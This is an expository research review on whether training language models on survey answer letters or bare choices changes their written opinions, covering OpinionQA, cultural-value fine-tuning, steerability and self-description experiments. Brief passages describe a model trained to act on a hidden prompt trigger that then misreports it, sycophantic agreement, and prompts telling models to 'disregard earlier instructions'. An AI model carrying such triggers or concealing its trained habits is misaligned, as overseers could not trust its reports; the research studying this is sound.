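A model can predict a group's answers without favouring them. SubPOP trains the same model to give liberal answers when the prompt describes a liberal and conservative answers when it describes a conservative, so the model has no single trained stance to look for in an essay. Accurate predictions show that it can connect groups with opinions, including on questions it hasn't seen. But every training prompt names a group, so these predictions don't show which position the model would take if a user asked for an essay without mentioning one.

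The wording of the training prompts may also affect what carries over. SubPOP's prompts treat the model as the respondent, while Cao and colleagues ask how someone else would answer. Mazeika and colleagues ask which outcome the model itself would prefer and don't mention a group, so their training changes the model's default choices. That is closer to giving it a view, but the evidence for the change comes almost entirely from the letters the model picks as answers. Comparing essays from models trained with each wording would show whether this difference matters, but none of these teams did so.

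Cao and colleagues say that their models are suitable only for predicting survey answers, and that their study can't show whether the training makes a model less biased in general use. Suh and colleagues caution that a model fine-tuned on human opinions doesn't necessarily share human values. These limits may not matter for predicting polls. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026), for example, describes fine-tuning Qwen3-14B to output one line with a predicted answer and no reasoning. *AlignSurvey* (2025) reports that specialised training roughly halved the Wasserstein distance for models of 7 to 8 billion weights.

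*MindVote* (2026), which tests how well models predict opinion on social media, found that models fine-tuned on traditional surveys did worse than general-purpose ones. Good results on a second survey therefore don't guarantee good predictions in other settings, let alone a change in what the model writes. Training on answer distributions can also have side effects. A model that Jo trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* stayed coherent but lost its creative abilities.

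## OpinionQA training that left free text unchanged

Jo trained a small assistant, Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, on the American public's survey answers and then asked it open questions, two of them about politics. The assistant became much better at predicting how the public answers survey questions, but Jo saw no difference in its answers to the open questions.

The training data were 70 per cent of the 1,506 questions in Jo's copy of OpinionQA. The prompts named no group, so each question had a single target, the public's overall distribution of answers. Jo used a measure of error called cross-entropy:

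Loss = −Σ *h* ln *m*

As in SubPOP's KL divergence, *h* is the share of human respondents who chose an option, and *m* is the model's probability for that option's letter. For a given question, the two measures differ only by a constant.

The average Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the public's was 0.22 before training. Afterwards it was 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on the test questions, so the model had not simply memorised the answers.

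Jo also tested whether training on one topic helped with others. For this, Jo collected more Pew questions, mostly from 2016 to 2019, and sorted them into eight topics, including religion, gender and the environment. Training on one topic brought the model closer to the public on the others in all but one of the comparisons. Three gains stood out. Training on politics or on COVID-19 helped with questions about trust in institutions, and training on AI and large technology companies helped with questions about subjects such as online dating and social media. Jo's explanation is that people's opinions on these topics are related.

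For the free-text test, Jo collected 100 replies to each of eight prompts from both the trained and the untuned model. The six non-political prompts were a greeting, questions about the model's favourite colour, the scientific method and the capital of France, and requests for a short story and a joke. The other two asked for the model's thoughts on the death penalty and universal healthcare. Jo read the replies for general trends and found no discernible difference between the models, which Jo considers unsurprising because the training involved only letters.

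Jo's *Family Feud* model, another copy of the same assistant, gave a different result. The game show is based on polls of 100 people. When asked for something people read besides books, for example, 49 said magazines. Training covered every token of these short text answers. The model's replies to the eight prompts became shorter, which Jo attributes to the model learning to end its answers early. It cut off about one story in three and told jokes without punchlines, asking why the scarecrow won an award and then stopping.

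### How much the null result shows

The *Family Feud* model shows that Jo's test could detect a large change in writing. But a missing punchline is much easier to notice than a slight lean towards abolishing the death penalty. Jo didn't rate the replies for stance, and a rise from 50 to 60 favourable replies in 100 is hard to see by reading them. Even with ratings, the difference would usually go undetected in samples of this size. Jo also used only two political prompts, so we can't infer whether the model's writing changed on the survey's other topics, such as guns and immigration.

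Training can shift a preference by too little to appear in sampled text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had the same Llama model write lists of invented words and rewarded the lists that another model, the judge, scored highly. The judge preferred one animal, and in a parallel run a different judge preferred another. With sloths and lemurs, the relative likelihood of the two names ended up about 18 per cent apart between the runs, in the direction of the judges' preferences. Yet the animals that the trained models named in sampled answers hardly changed. The same kind of measurement would make Jo's test more sensitive. A researcher could compare the probabilities that the trained and untuned models assign to a paragraph in favour of the death penalty and to one against it.

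The neutrality norm might also have hidden a change. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), researchers shifted the internal activity of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in the same directions, which were associated with partisan content. The base model produced partisan text on subjects such as abortion, while the instruction-tuned model stayed balanced. This was a temporary intervention rather than training, but it suggests that the habits of an assistant like Jo's can keep a political shift out of its writing.

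The training target is also a problem, because when the public is divided, readers have no single stance to look for in the model's writing. If the untuned model already set out both sides of the death penalty debate, a model that had fully absorbed the public's disagreement might write much the same thing.

Training towards a partisan target would make the test clearer, because essays from two models trained in opposite directions should lean in opposite directions if the training reaches free text. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained such pairs on OpinionQA with feedback from simulated users, 90 per cent of them Democrats for one model and 90 per cent Republicans for the other. The paired models then chose different answers on 12 to 41 per cent of unseen questions, depending on the model family, but the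 team tested only multiple-choice answers.

Their results also show how much the strength of training matters. The two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model about as small as Jo's, disagreed on 40.9 per cent of the unseen questions after the main training, but on only 3.1 per cent after milder training. Jo kept the version that best predicted the survey answers on a separate set of questions. This is sensible for predicting surveys, but it may stop the training before the model's essays change.

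Jo's result is therefore good evidence that training on answer letters didn't greatly change this model's writing. It is much weaker evidence against a modest change in the model's opinions, and larger models may behave differently. Dierking and colleagues, for example, trained larger models on one side's answers and found a change in free text.

### Learning the letters without the subject

Jo's loss depends on only one token, the letter after "Answer:". The model computes a raw score for each letter and converts the scores into probabilities. As a letter's score rises, the loss changes at a rate of *m* − *h*, the model's probability for that letter minus the public's share. Suppose the untuned model gives "A top priority", option A in the education question, a probability of 0.80. The public's share was 0.538, so *m* − *h* is 0.262 and training lowers A's score. It raises the scores of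 letters whose probabilities are too low.

These adjustments may also change the model's essays, but the loss doesn't measure the essays. Training can therefore succeed through a letter shortcut, a change that improves the letter probabilities without changing how the model treats the subject.

The simplest shortcut is for the model to become less confident. Jo compared the fine-tuned model with an untuned one at an adjusted temperature. Raising the temperature makes the probabilities of the answer letters more even but doesn't change their ranking.

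| Model | Average distance from the public's answers |
|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.22 |
| Untuned, one temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| Untuned, best temperature for each question | 0.11 |
| Fine-tuned, test questions | 0.13 |

Using a single temperature for all questions, which adds no information about any particular opinion, produced more than half of the improvement that fine-tuning did. Choosing the best temperature for each question did slightly better than fine-tuning. This can't be used for prediction, because it requires knowing the public's answers in advance, but it shows that a model can get this close to the public's answers without changing which option it ranks first on any question.

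Lower confidence could also explain some of the improvement across topics, since it helps on religion as much as on technology. The larger gains between related topics suggest that the model also learned something about the subjects, unless the untuned model had more room to improve on those topics.

Jo's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, also suggest that the training affected how the model handles answer letters. In almost all of the 15 subjects Jo plotted, the survey-trained model spread its probability more evenly over the letters and got fewer questions right. Jo guesses that training on letters confused the model on other multiple-choice questions. Lower confidence explains the more even probabilities but not the extra mistakes, because it doesn't change which letter is most probable. The training must have changed that on some questions. Perhaps the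 model learned which letters tend to be popular in surveys and favored them in law and mathematics questions too.

The *Family Feud* model, whose training answers contained no option letters, improved on MMLU. Training on option letters thus changed how the model answered multiple-choice questions unrelated to politics, while its replies to open political questions looked the same. This is consistent with much of the change being specific to the question format.

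### Letter habits in untrained models

Models often tend to pick certain answer letters before anyone trains them on surveys. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey. All the models had a substantial bias involving the letter A, especially those with a few billion weights or fewer. When the researchers averaged the answers over every possible order of the options, the pretrained models gave each option nearly the same probability, so their original answers had mostly reflected the order and letters of the options.

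The problem is smaller in newer, larger models. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answer to each of the four positions in turn on MMLU. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy varied by 15.3 percentage points depending on the position, and by 56.9 points when the prompt included five worked examples. GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 3.6 points without the examples and 2.2 points with them. Asking Qwen3-1.7B to think step by step reduced its variation to 5.1 points.

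Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, give an example from a small Phi-3 model. The question asks what type of energy a radiator gives off, and the options are heat, light, solar and electrical. The model answered A when A was heat, and still answered A when the researchers reordered the options so that A was electrical, solar or light.

They call it a flip when the model's chosen option changes with the order of the options. When every option appears equally often in every position, the unevenness of a model's letter choices equals the share of questions that flip multiplied by how unevenly the answers to those questions are spread across the letters. An overall unevenness of 0.02 could mean that 40 per cent of questions flip and their answers have an unevenness of 0.05, or that 10 per cent flip and their answers have an unevenness of 0.2.

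This matters for survey training because a model can stop favouring one letter and still answer without regard to the content of the options. Ok and colleagues tested 41 models, including Jo's, estimating each model's bias toward particular letters and removing it from the probabilities. The answers became more evenly spread, but the share of questions on which the answer flipped barely changed.

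The letter a model picks may also differ from the answer it would write to the same question. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the most probable first letter with the full written reply on 414 OpinionQA questions about public issues. The two disagreed 66.2 per cent of the time for the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 and 13.3 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter version. Refusals caused much, but not all, of the disagreement. When the prompt included a sample question with the answer "C", the larger model's most probable letter was C about 85 per cent of the time, while its written answers were more evenly spread.

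According to *Look at the Text* (2024), a model's written answers to knowledge questions are generally more accurate than its letter choices. Training that changes the letter might therefore not change even the written reply to the same survey question, let alone an essay.

Recent models also sometimes fail to write the right reply even when they can choose it. Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *PairPref*, gave eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, a user's preference and two situations, only one of which suited the preference. One user drank only hand-poured coffee, but in the second situation had only enough credit for the self-service urn. Claude Opus 5 picked the right reply in both situations, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and buy coffee elsewhere. Even on pairs where a model had chosen correctly both times, it followed the preference in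 both written answers, including the one where it didn't suit, 72 to 92 per cent of the time. None of these models had extra training on the task, so a gap between choosing and writing can occur without a letter shortcut learned in fine-tuning.

### Checks for a letter shortcut

The simplest check is to reverse the options and see whether the model still favours the same ones. With four options, though, reversal swaps A with D and B with C, so it doesn't detect a preference for the two outer letters over the two inner ones. Rotating the options until each has appeared in every position solves this.

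*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a useful test for rotated questions. If a model ignores the content of the options, its probability of choosing an option depends only on that option's position, so the option's probabilities across all the positions add up to 1. On Jo's education question, a researcher could put "A top priority" in each of the four positions and add up its four probabilities. A model that had learned only to favor certain letters would score 1. A model that matched the public regardless of position would give the option 0.538 each time and score 2.15.

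Rotating the answers doesn't show whether a model favors the letter D or the last position, because D is always last. In *PageRecall* (2026), for example, a question-answering system chose D for 22 of 50 questions, and either explanation fits the results from the original order. A researcher could separate the two by replacing A to D with numbers or unfamiliar letters, or by listing the letters out of order. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the bias involving A remained when A could appear anywhere in the list. If survey training improves the results with A to D but not with new labels, the model has probably learned something about the letters.

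A stricter check removes the labels and compares the probabilities of the written answers, such as "A top priority" and "Should not be done". Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities because they contain more tokens, so the useful measure is how much each answer's probability changes from the untuned model. If the letter probabilities move towards the public's answers and the written-answer probabilities don't, training on letters hasn't carried over to even the shortest written form of the opinion.

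*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examines components inside a model, called attention heads, that pass on a user's stated opinion in multiple-choice questions. The same heads did this for trivia questions without answer options, so they were not just tracking letters. A similar experiment on a survey-trained model could show whether training changed how the model represents an opinion or only how it picks a letter.

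### A trained value that didn't reach moral judgments

The closest thing to a second null result comes from Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion weights to rate statements about ten values from 1 to 6. For each value, they trained a separate version to give a 1 to statements about that value and keep the original ratings for the other statements. A control version learned all the original ratings. Like answer letters, ratings come without any explanation, but a 1 always means that the value is unimportant, whereas the meaning of A changes with every question.

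The models then judged stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Nie and colleagues gave a model a positive score if its probabilities moved towards the verdict that someone who cared less about the value would give.

Five of the seven values with enough stories had positive scores in all three models. Conformity was an exception. Training lowered the models' ratings of unseen statements about it, but the scores on the stories were −3.6, −2.4 and −3.0 per cent. The models had learned to rate conformity as unimportant but had not become more lenient towards people who broke with expectations.

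The researchers suspected that the wording of the training statements was the cause. About three-quarters of the conformity statements used words such as "follow", "obey" and "rules", and only a fifth used words for active behaviour such as "choose" or "support". When the team rewrote them in more active terms and trained again, all three scores became positive, at 3.6, 2.8 and 2.0 per cent. Rewriting statements about three other values in less active terms weakened their effect in every model. Whether a value transfers can therefore depend on how the training statements are worded, even when the training format stays the same.

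Nie and colleagues, unlike Jo, found no serious loss of general ability on MMLU. Their models were larger and learned ratings instead of letters, so it is unclear which difference mattered. For the stories, they measured the probabilities the models assigned to three fixed verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models' essays or advice would have changed.

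## Cultural-value training that did change free text

Dierking and colleagues used two-choice questions to train models to favour one side of everyday disagreements over values. They then removed the answer choices and asked the models to explain their view in a few sentences. These written answers moved most of the way to the trained side, whereas Jo had seen no difference in free text after training on answer letters.

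### Everyday questions with two reasonable answers

The questions come from *CDEval* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset for comparing the cultural leanings of language models. GPT-4 wrote the 2,953 questions, and research students checked and edited them. Each question has two answers, one for each end of a value dimension. The six dimensions come from Geert Hofstede's research on differences between national cultures.

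| Dimension | One pole | Opposite pole | Example of a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Equal voice | Respect for hierarchy | Whether to argue with a team leader |
| Individualism | Loyalty to the group | Personal choice | Whether to assess pupils singly or as a class |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Flexibility | Predictability | Whether to fix a trip's itinerary in advance |
| Achievement (originally "masculinity") | Care and quality of life | Competition and status | Which career goals matter most |
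| Long-term orientation | Tradition and present benefits | Future rewards | Whether lasting job satisfaction outweighs immediate perks |
| Indulgence | Restraint | Enjoyment | Whether recreation needs limits |

The team trained on 1,417 questions and tested on the other 1,536. Of the test questions, 826 were about work and family, which the training left out, and 710 were from areas it covered, such as education and the arts.

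Both answers to each question are reasonable, and the untrained models could usually argue for either. If a trained model can no longer argue for one of them, the training is probably the cause. The same values also recur across subjects, so the team can train a model to prefer predictability using questions about travel and test it on questions about work.

### Three ways to train towards one pole

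Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate a target answer, which here was always the option sentence for the chosen pole. The team used SFT to train twelve copies each of Llama-3.1, Gemma-4 and GPT-4.1 mini, one for each pole of each dimension. Each copy of Llama-3.1 saw its 219 to 254 training questions three times in each order of the options, for a total of 1,314 to 1,524 updates.

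Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds a second model, called the reward model. It learns from comparisons between answers to give each answer a score. The main model then learns to prefer high-scoring answers, while a penalty keeps it close to its original behaviour. No people compared answers in this experiment; the researchers simply marked the chosen pole's answer as the better one. They varied a setting called β, which determines how much the score counts relative to the penalty. With two options, the best trade-off is:

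new odds = old odds × exp(β × score difference)

For example, the reward model that favoured competition and status typically scored the answer reflecting those values 0.08 points higher than the other. If the untrained model chose that answer 20 per cent of the time, the formula raises this to 27 per cent at β = 5 and 93 per cent at β = 50. The team used this method on Llama-3.1.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on the same comparisons, without a reward model. The team used it on GPT-4.1 mini.

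The reward models received open questions, each paired with an option sentence as the reply, but none of the three methods had the main model write its own answers during training.

### How far the written answers moved

In the free-text test on the held-out questions, GPT-5.6-Luna rated the stance of each answer from 1 to 7. The ends of the scale are the two poles, and 4 means the answer gave weight to both or took no position. The researchers reversed the scale for half of the models so that 7 always means the trained side. The main results are for Llama-3.1 after SFT, averaged over the twelve copies.

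| Updates | Free text, no instruction to take a side | Free text, told to take the opposite side | Multiple choice, follows instructions to take either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 6.28 | 88% |
| 48 | 5.54 | 5.94 | 27% |
| 1,314 | 6.11 | 4.89 | 0.7% |
| Final | 6.09 | 5.12 | 0.9% |

The prompts in the last two columns ask for a particular position. When the prompt did not ask for one, as in the first column of scores, the score rose by 2.09 points, about 70 per cent of the 3-point distance from balance to the end of the scale.

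The starting score of 4.00 comes from how the team calculated it and doesn't mean that the untrained model wrote balanced answers. Suppose its answers averaged 5 on the scale from flexibility to predictability. That would count as 5 for the copy to be trained toward predictability and 3 for the copy to be trained toward flexibility, which average to 4. Any other starting answers would also give an average of 4.

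The final score is easier to interpret. An average of 6.09 means that two copies trained towards opposite poles ended up about 4.2 points apart, out of a possible 6. Fine-tuning in general can't explain this gap, and Jo's experiment had no pair of oppositely trained copies to compare.

Most of the change came very early. The first 48 updates, each on a single question, produced about three-quarters of the total change in the free-text score.

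In multiple choice, the final models preferred the trained answer on almost 100 per cent of the held-out questions, including 99 per cent of those about work and about family. This percentage counts every question on which the trained answer was more likely, even by a small margin, while the free-text score measures how strongly the average answer took the trained side. The two results therefore don't mean that the training worked less well in text, where a 6 on the judge's scale is already a clear position.

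RLHF also changed the written answers, and the change grew with β. The final free-text score was 4.42 at β = 5, 5.50 at β = 50 and 6.16 at β = 1,000. The corresponding multiple-choice figures were 52, 90 and 92 per cent. At β = 5, the models mostly stayed on the side they had favoured before training. At β = 1,000, the judge accepted only 67 per cent of the written answers as real attempts at the question, so the score of 6.16 excludes about a third of them.

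With DPO, GPT-4.1 mini chose the trained answer almost every time at every setting, but the team reports unprompted free-text positions only for Llama-3.1. DPO may not change writing as much as SFT does. When Nie and colleagues compared the two methods on moral judgments of Reddit stories, SFT moved their three models' probabilities in the expected direction by 5.1 to 18.5 per cent on average, while DPO changed them by −3.6 to 1.1 per cent.

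### When the training answers disagree

The researchers also repeated the RLHF runs with reward models trained on mixed preferences. When 75 per cent of the comparisons favoured one pole and the rest favoured the other, the models trained at β = 1,000 chose the majority's side on 93 per cent of the questions, about as often as with unanimous comparisons. With a 55/45 split, they chose the majority's side on 70 per cent.

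Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, found a similar exaggeration with survey answers. They trained models on mixtures of two groups' majority answers to OpinionQA questions, for example 70 per cent Democratic and 30 per cent Republican. When asked reworded training questions, the models favoured the larger group by more than its share of the training data. Having the models reason before answering reduced the effect.

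Both results show that some disagreement in the training data isn't enough to keep a model balanced. The models were choosing between options in both cases, though, so the results don't show how one-sided their essays would become. To keep models balanced, Dierking and colleagues also propose stance-distribution matching, which trains a model's written answers towards a chosen mix of positions.

### Writing for a side the model no longer picks

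The formats also differed in steerability, or how well a model takes a position when the prompt tells it to. In the multiple-choice test, the prompt stated a principle, such as putting personal choice first, and told the model to pick the answer that fitted it. A question counted as steerable only if the model picked the fitting answer for each of two opposing principles. Before this training, Llama-3.1 did so on 88 per cent of the held-out questions. The final SFT models did so on 0.9 per cent, because they picked the trained answer whichever principle the prompt stated.

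In free text, the average score for following such instructions fell only from 6.28 to 5.85, where 7 means full compliance. Part of the contrast with multiple choice comes from the scoring, because the free-text average includes instructions to argue for the trained side, for which the models' final score was 6.59. A model that always argued for the trained side would average about 4 in free text but score zero in multiple choice.

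The fairer comparison uses only the instructions to take the side opposite the trained one. With these instructions, the free-text score fell substantially, from 6.28 to 5.12, but the answers still leaned towards the requested side on average. Without instructions, the same models scored 6.09 for the trained side, or 1.91 measured from the opposite side, so the instruction moved their writing by about 3.2 points.

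The prompts may also explain some of the difference. The free-text version told the model to write as though the requested view were its own long-held one, while the multiple-choice version asked it to apply a principle. Even so, someone who saw only the multiple-choice results would wrongly conclude that the models could no longer take the opposite side at all, when they could still argue for it in a few sentences.

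Other results suggest that this ability fades later in writing than in multiple choice. At each stage of SFT, the team scored 75 of the answers GPT-4.1 mini wrote for the opposite side, and the scores fell clearly only at the last two stages. In the RLHF runs, free-text steerability was still between 5.96 and 6.17 after 48 updates but ended between 4.30 and 5.50. It fell even at the weakest settings of β, to 4.31 at β = 10 and 5.38 at β = 1,000, so the length of training seems to have mattered more than the strength of the reward.

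Liu and colleagues found that political survey training can also make models hard to redirect. They told Llama-3.1-8B models to disregard earlier instructions and pick the other party's majority answer. Models that had favoured Republican answers since their first stage of training switched on only 1 to 2 per cent of the questions where they had agreed with Republicans. Models with a lasting Democratic preference switched on 11 to 14 per cent, and models whose first stage was balanced and whose Democratic preference came later switched on 39 to 54 per cent. Two models that give the same survey answers can therefore differ in how easily a prompt changes those answers, depending on their earlier training.

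Some loss of steerability also occurs in ordinary assistants. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) gave models a few examples, such as one person's survey answers, and tested how well they predicted the next one. Instruction-tuned models were significantly less accurate than their pretrained versions in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in only seven. On free-text datasets, the instruction-tuned version gave the real text a lower probability than the pretrained one did in 117 of 144 comparisons. These results aren't directly comparable with those of Dierking and colleagues, because they measure adaptation to examples rather than obedience to an instruction, but they suggest that the loss can affect free text too.

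### Repairing steerability with recognition questions

A model that fails to take the opposite side might no longer recognise which answer belongs to that side, or it might recognise the answer and still not choose it. To distinguish these possibilities, Dierking and colleagues showed the model a principle and both answers, and asked which answer fitted the principle better. The prompt made clear that the question was not about the model's own preference.

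Llama-3.1 recognised the matching answers for both poles on 76 per cent of the questions before SFT, but on only 11 per cent afterwards. Recognition also failed on most of the questions where steering failed. On a smaller number, the models recognised the right answer but still picked the other one.

The researchers then trained the final SFT models further on recognition questions alone. They added a principle to each of the original training questions and trained the models to output the option sentence that matched it, covering both poles. Recognition on held-out questions rose to 94 per cent and steerability to 95 per cent, both higher than before any training. When the prompt named no principle, the models still chose the originally trained side on 90 per cent of questions.

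The repair also worked in free text. The instruction-following score rose to 6.63 for each pole, compared with 6.28 in the untrained model. Without instructions, the models still wrote in favour of the trained side, although the score dropped from 6.09 to 5.44. The recognition training also contained no free-text answers, so this is further evidence that training on option sentences can change writing.

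But the repair was uneven. The copy trained towards tradition and present benefits kept its trained preference on only 35 per cent of questions and went back to the opposite side on most of them. The judge accepted 87 per cent of the written answers overall, but only 21 per cent of those from the copy trained towards care and quality of life. The recognition prompts also resembled the steering prompts, so the models may have learned to handle that kind of prompt without regaining a general understanding of the opposing view. The researchers say the experiment doesn't establish that lost recognition causes lost steerability.

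### How far the free-text result reaches

The team ran each training setting once and sampled one text per question. Having only one text per question is a small problem, because each copy answered at least 233 held-out questions. Ratings between 1 and 7 can't have a standard deviation much above 3, so if the judge accepted all the answers, the standard error of one copy's average is at most 3/√233, or about 0.2 points. That is far too small to explain a shift of 2.09. The single training run matters more for fine comparisons, such as between neighbouring values of β, because repeating the training with the questions in a different order might change the scores somewhat.

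The bigger limit is that the free-text test closely resembles the training. Both use a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's message, that describes the task as a questionnaire about cultural values and calls for the perspective the model would normally take. A model could learn to favour predictability whenever it fills in this questionnaire and still plan a user's holiday as it did before. The test can't distinguish that from a change in all the model's writing.

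Some questions still state both sides of a choice after the answer options are removed. One asks whether long-term job satisfaction matters more than immediate perks, which is only slightly different from multiple choice. Another asks how detailed a trip's itinerary should be, which leaves the model to work out the possible positions.

The prompt probably also weakened the neutrality norm. When Wang and colleagues, who created CDEval, put 60 of their questions to GPT-4 without options in 2023, it set out both sides without a preference in about five out of six answers. So even mild subjects can produce balanced text when the prompt doesn't ask for a view. The scoring may hide some of this caution, because the judge excluded answers that only described when each side might apply and didn't address the situation in the question. It gave a 4 to balanced answers that did address the situation.

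Nie and colleagues provide some evidence that trained values affect other kinds of decisions. They also had their models play text-based adventure games. All three models scored fewer points after being trained to rate achievement as unimportant, while lowering their ratings of power had mixed effects. The models still picked each move from a list, though, and the researchers say future work should test open-ended advice and long-form text.

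### The repeat with political and religious questions

Dierking and colleagues repeated the SFT experiment on more contested subjects, using Pew surveys conducted since 2019. They looked for questions that divided very liberal Democrats from very conservative Republicans, and atheists from Protestants. They merged the answers to each question into two opposing positions, and kept the question only if more than 65 per cent of one group held one position and more than 65 per cent of the other group held the opposite one. This left 719 political and 97 religious questions, about half of which they set aside for testing.

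Llama-3.1 already gave the liberal answer to 82 per cent of the political test questions before the researchers trained one copy of it towards each group.

| Held-out questions | Politics | Religion |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained group's side after SFT | 93% | 89% |
| Steerable before SFT | 46% | 42% |
| Steerable after SFT | 31% | 32% |
| Steerable after recognition training | 66% | 78% |
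| Chooses the trained group's side after recognition training | 90% | 89% |

The religious results come from only 50 test questions. The political results show that training on option sentences can shift a model's choices on divisive subjects in either direction, even against its initial lean. Steerability fell less than on the cultural questions, mainly because it was low to begin with.

All these figures come from the probabilities of the answer letters, and the team reports no free-text scores for the Pew models. The experiment therefore shows a large change in writing only for itineraries, careers and school assessment. It did not test whether the model trained on conservative Republicans' answers would also write conservative opinions about abortion or taxes, where an assistant's neutrality norm is likely to be stronger.

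Liu and colleagues provide indirect evidence that training on contested survey questions can affect the other text a model writes. They took pairs of Llama-3.1-8B models with opposite preferences, for example for Democratic and Republican answers, and had each model write solutions to school mathematics problems. They then fine-tuned smaller models on those solutions, which contained no explicit opinion questions. In every pairing, the smaller models' survey answers differed in the same direction as those of the models that had written the solutions. The survey training must have changed the solutions in a way that another model could learn from, but such a change is very different from an argument that a reader would recognise as partisan.

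## Models trained on bare choices and then asked to explain themselves

Researchers have looked for trained preferences in models' text by simply asking the models about them. The models' training data contained choices or names but no reasons. Models trained to take gambles described themselves as risk-seeking. Models trained to name favourite sports teams gave unusual ratings on political questions, and their explanations sometimes contradicted the ratings.

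### Risky choices and one-word self-descriptions

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on gambling choices between a risky option and a safe one, where the same kind of option was always the right answer. Wang, Engels and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) and noted that the training data did not label either option as risky or safe. The fine-tuned models still gave answers such as "I am risky" when asked about themselves.

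A separate study, *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025), uses similar questions. In one, option A gives a 50 per cent chance of winning $100 and a 50 per cent chance of winning $200. Option B gives a 60 per cent chance of $120 and a 40 per cent chance of $140. A is riskier, because its outcomes are $100 apart and B's are $20 apart. But A also pays more on average ($150, compared with $128), so a model could pick it without favouring risk. Other questions in the study give both options the same average. "Pick the riskier one" becomes the rule that fits best only over many such choices.

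Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment on Gemma-2-9B in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. They trained the model on choices such as one between a 50 per cent chance of a large reward and a smaller certain reward. Then they asked it whether it preferred risk or safety, which way its fine-tuning had pushed its choices between lotteries, and how risk-seeking it was on a scale from 0 to 100. Every answer they scored was consistent with the training.

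They give no score for the untuned model, so it is unclear how much of this came from the tuning. The closest thing to a baseline is a related test on a Qwen model. When the researchers gave that model an internal change learned from training on insecure code, only 10 to 11 per cent of its answers to the risk questions counted as accurate self-descriptions.

These tests differ from the training questions more in subject than in format. "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" gives both options and can be answered in one word, so it is almost a forced-choice question. The model could not get the right answers through a habit of favouring certain letters, but its answers don't show that it would write differently about risk in a longer text.

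To see what the training had changed inside their model, Gemma 3 12B, Wang, Engels and colleagues trained a small set of extra weights in one layer and recorded what these added to the model's internal activity. The weights added nearly the same vector, or list of numbers, every time, even when the model was reading an unrelated passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French fleet. For a model trained towards safe choices, the words most closely associated with the vector included "cautious" and "lowering". Adding a vector of this kind to the untuned model was enough to produce the self-descriptions.

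Their explanation is that the model already represents risk internally and uses this representation for many tasks. Training on choices shifts the model towards "risky" or "safe" in general, which changes both its choices and its self-descriptions. If this is right, the same shift could affect an essay the model writes about investing.

However, a general shift could also make the model give riskier answers about everyone. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models with no special training to predict their own behaviour on nine tests. The predictions correlated at 0.04 with the models' actual behaviour, or 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions. The same models' answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behaviour just as well, with a correlation of 0.28. Anyone repeating the risk experiment can add a similar control by asking the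 model whether AI assistants in general prefer risk or safety. If training changes that answer as much as it changes the model's answer about itself, the model has learned an association with risk rather than a fact about itself.

The self-descriptions also failed in one version of the experiment, where models learned to gamble only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. When Wang, Engels and colleagues repeated this version, the trained model followed the rule almost perfectly on new examples but did worse than the untuned model at reporting it. Betley and colleagues had gotten better results, so the ability to describe a conditional habit may depend on the model or the training settings.

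### Reporting how much each feature counts

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini could report something more detailed than a broad tendency such as "risky". It asked them how much weight they gave each feature of a product or a home when choosing.

They invented 100 decision-makers, each choosing one kind of thing. Macbeth was shopping for a condo, for example, and Jason Bourne for a central vacuum system. The two options always differed on the same five features, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each feature. The right answer was the option with the higher score:

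Score = Σ *w* × *x*

Here *w* is the weight of a feature, *x* is the option's rescaled value on that feature, and the sum covers all five features. Suppose only two features mattered to Bourne, with weights of 80 for hose reach and 30 for suction power. An option with values of 0.9 and 0.2 would score 78, and one with values of 0.3 and 0.8 would score 48, so the training answer would be the first option's letter. The weights never appeared in the training data, which consisted of 50 choices for each decision-maker.

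The team then used choices between new options to estimate the weights the models had learned. In separate conversations, it asked the models to make further decisions but report only the five weights, so the models couldn't work out their preferences by rereading their choices. They also couldn't rely much on common sense, since Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
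|---|---|---|
| Intended weights and weights estimated from choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Estimated weights and the untuned model's reports | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Estimated weights and the trained model's reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Comparison with the untuned models shows that training on letters made the reports more accurate. The reports were still rough, as their correlation of 0.54 with the weights accounts for only about 29 per cent of the variation. The models were similarly accurate about preferences nobody had trained into them, with correlations of 0.46 and 0.40.

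The last row comes from models that were also trained on correct reports for half of the decision-makers and then reported on the other half. This training also raised the correlations for the untrained preferences, to 0.71 and 0.70, so it did more than teach the models to repeat particular weights.

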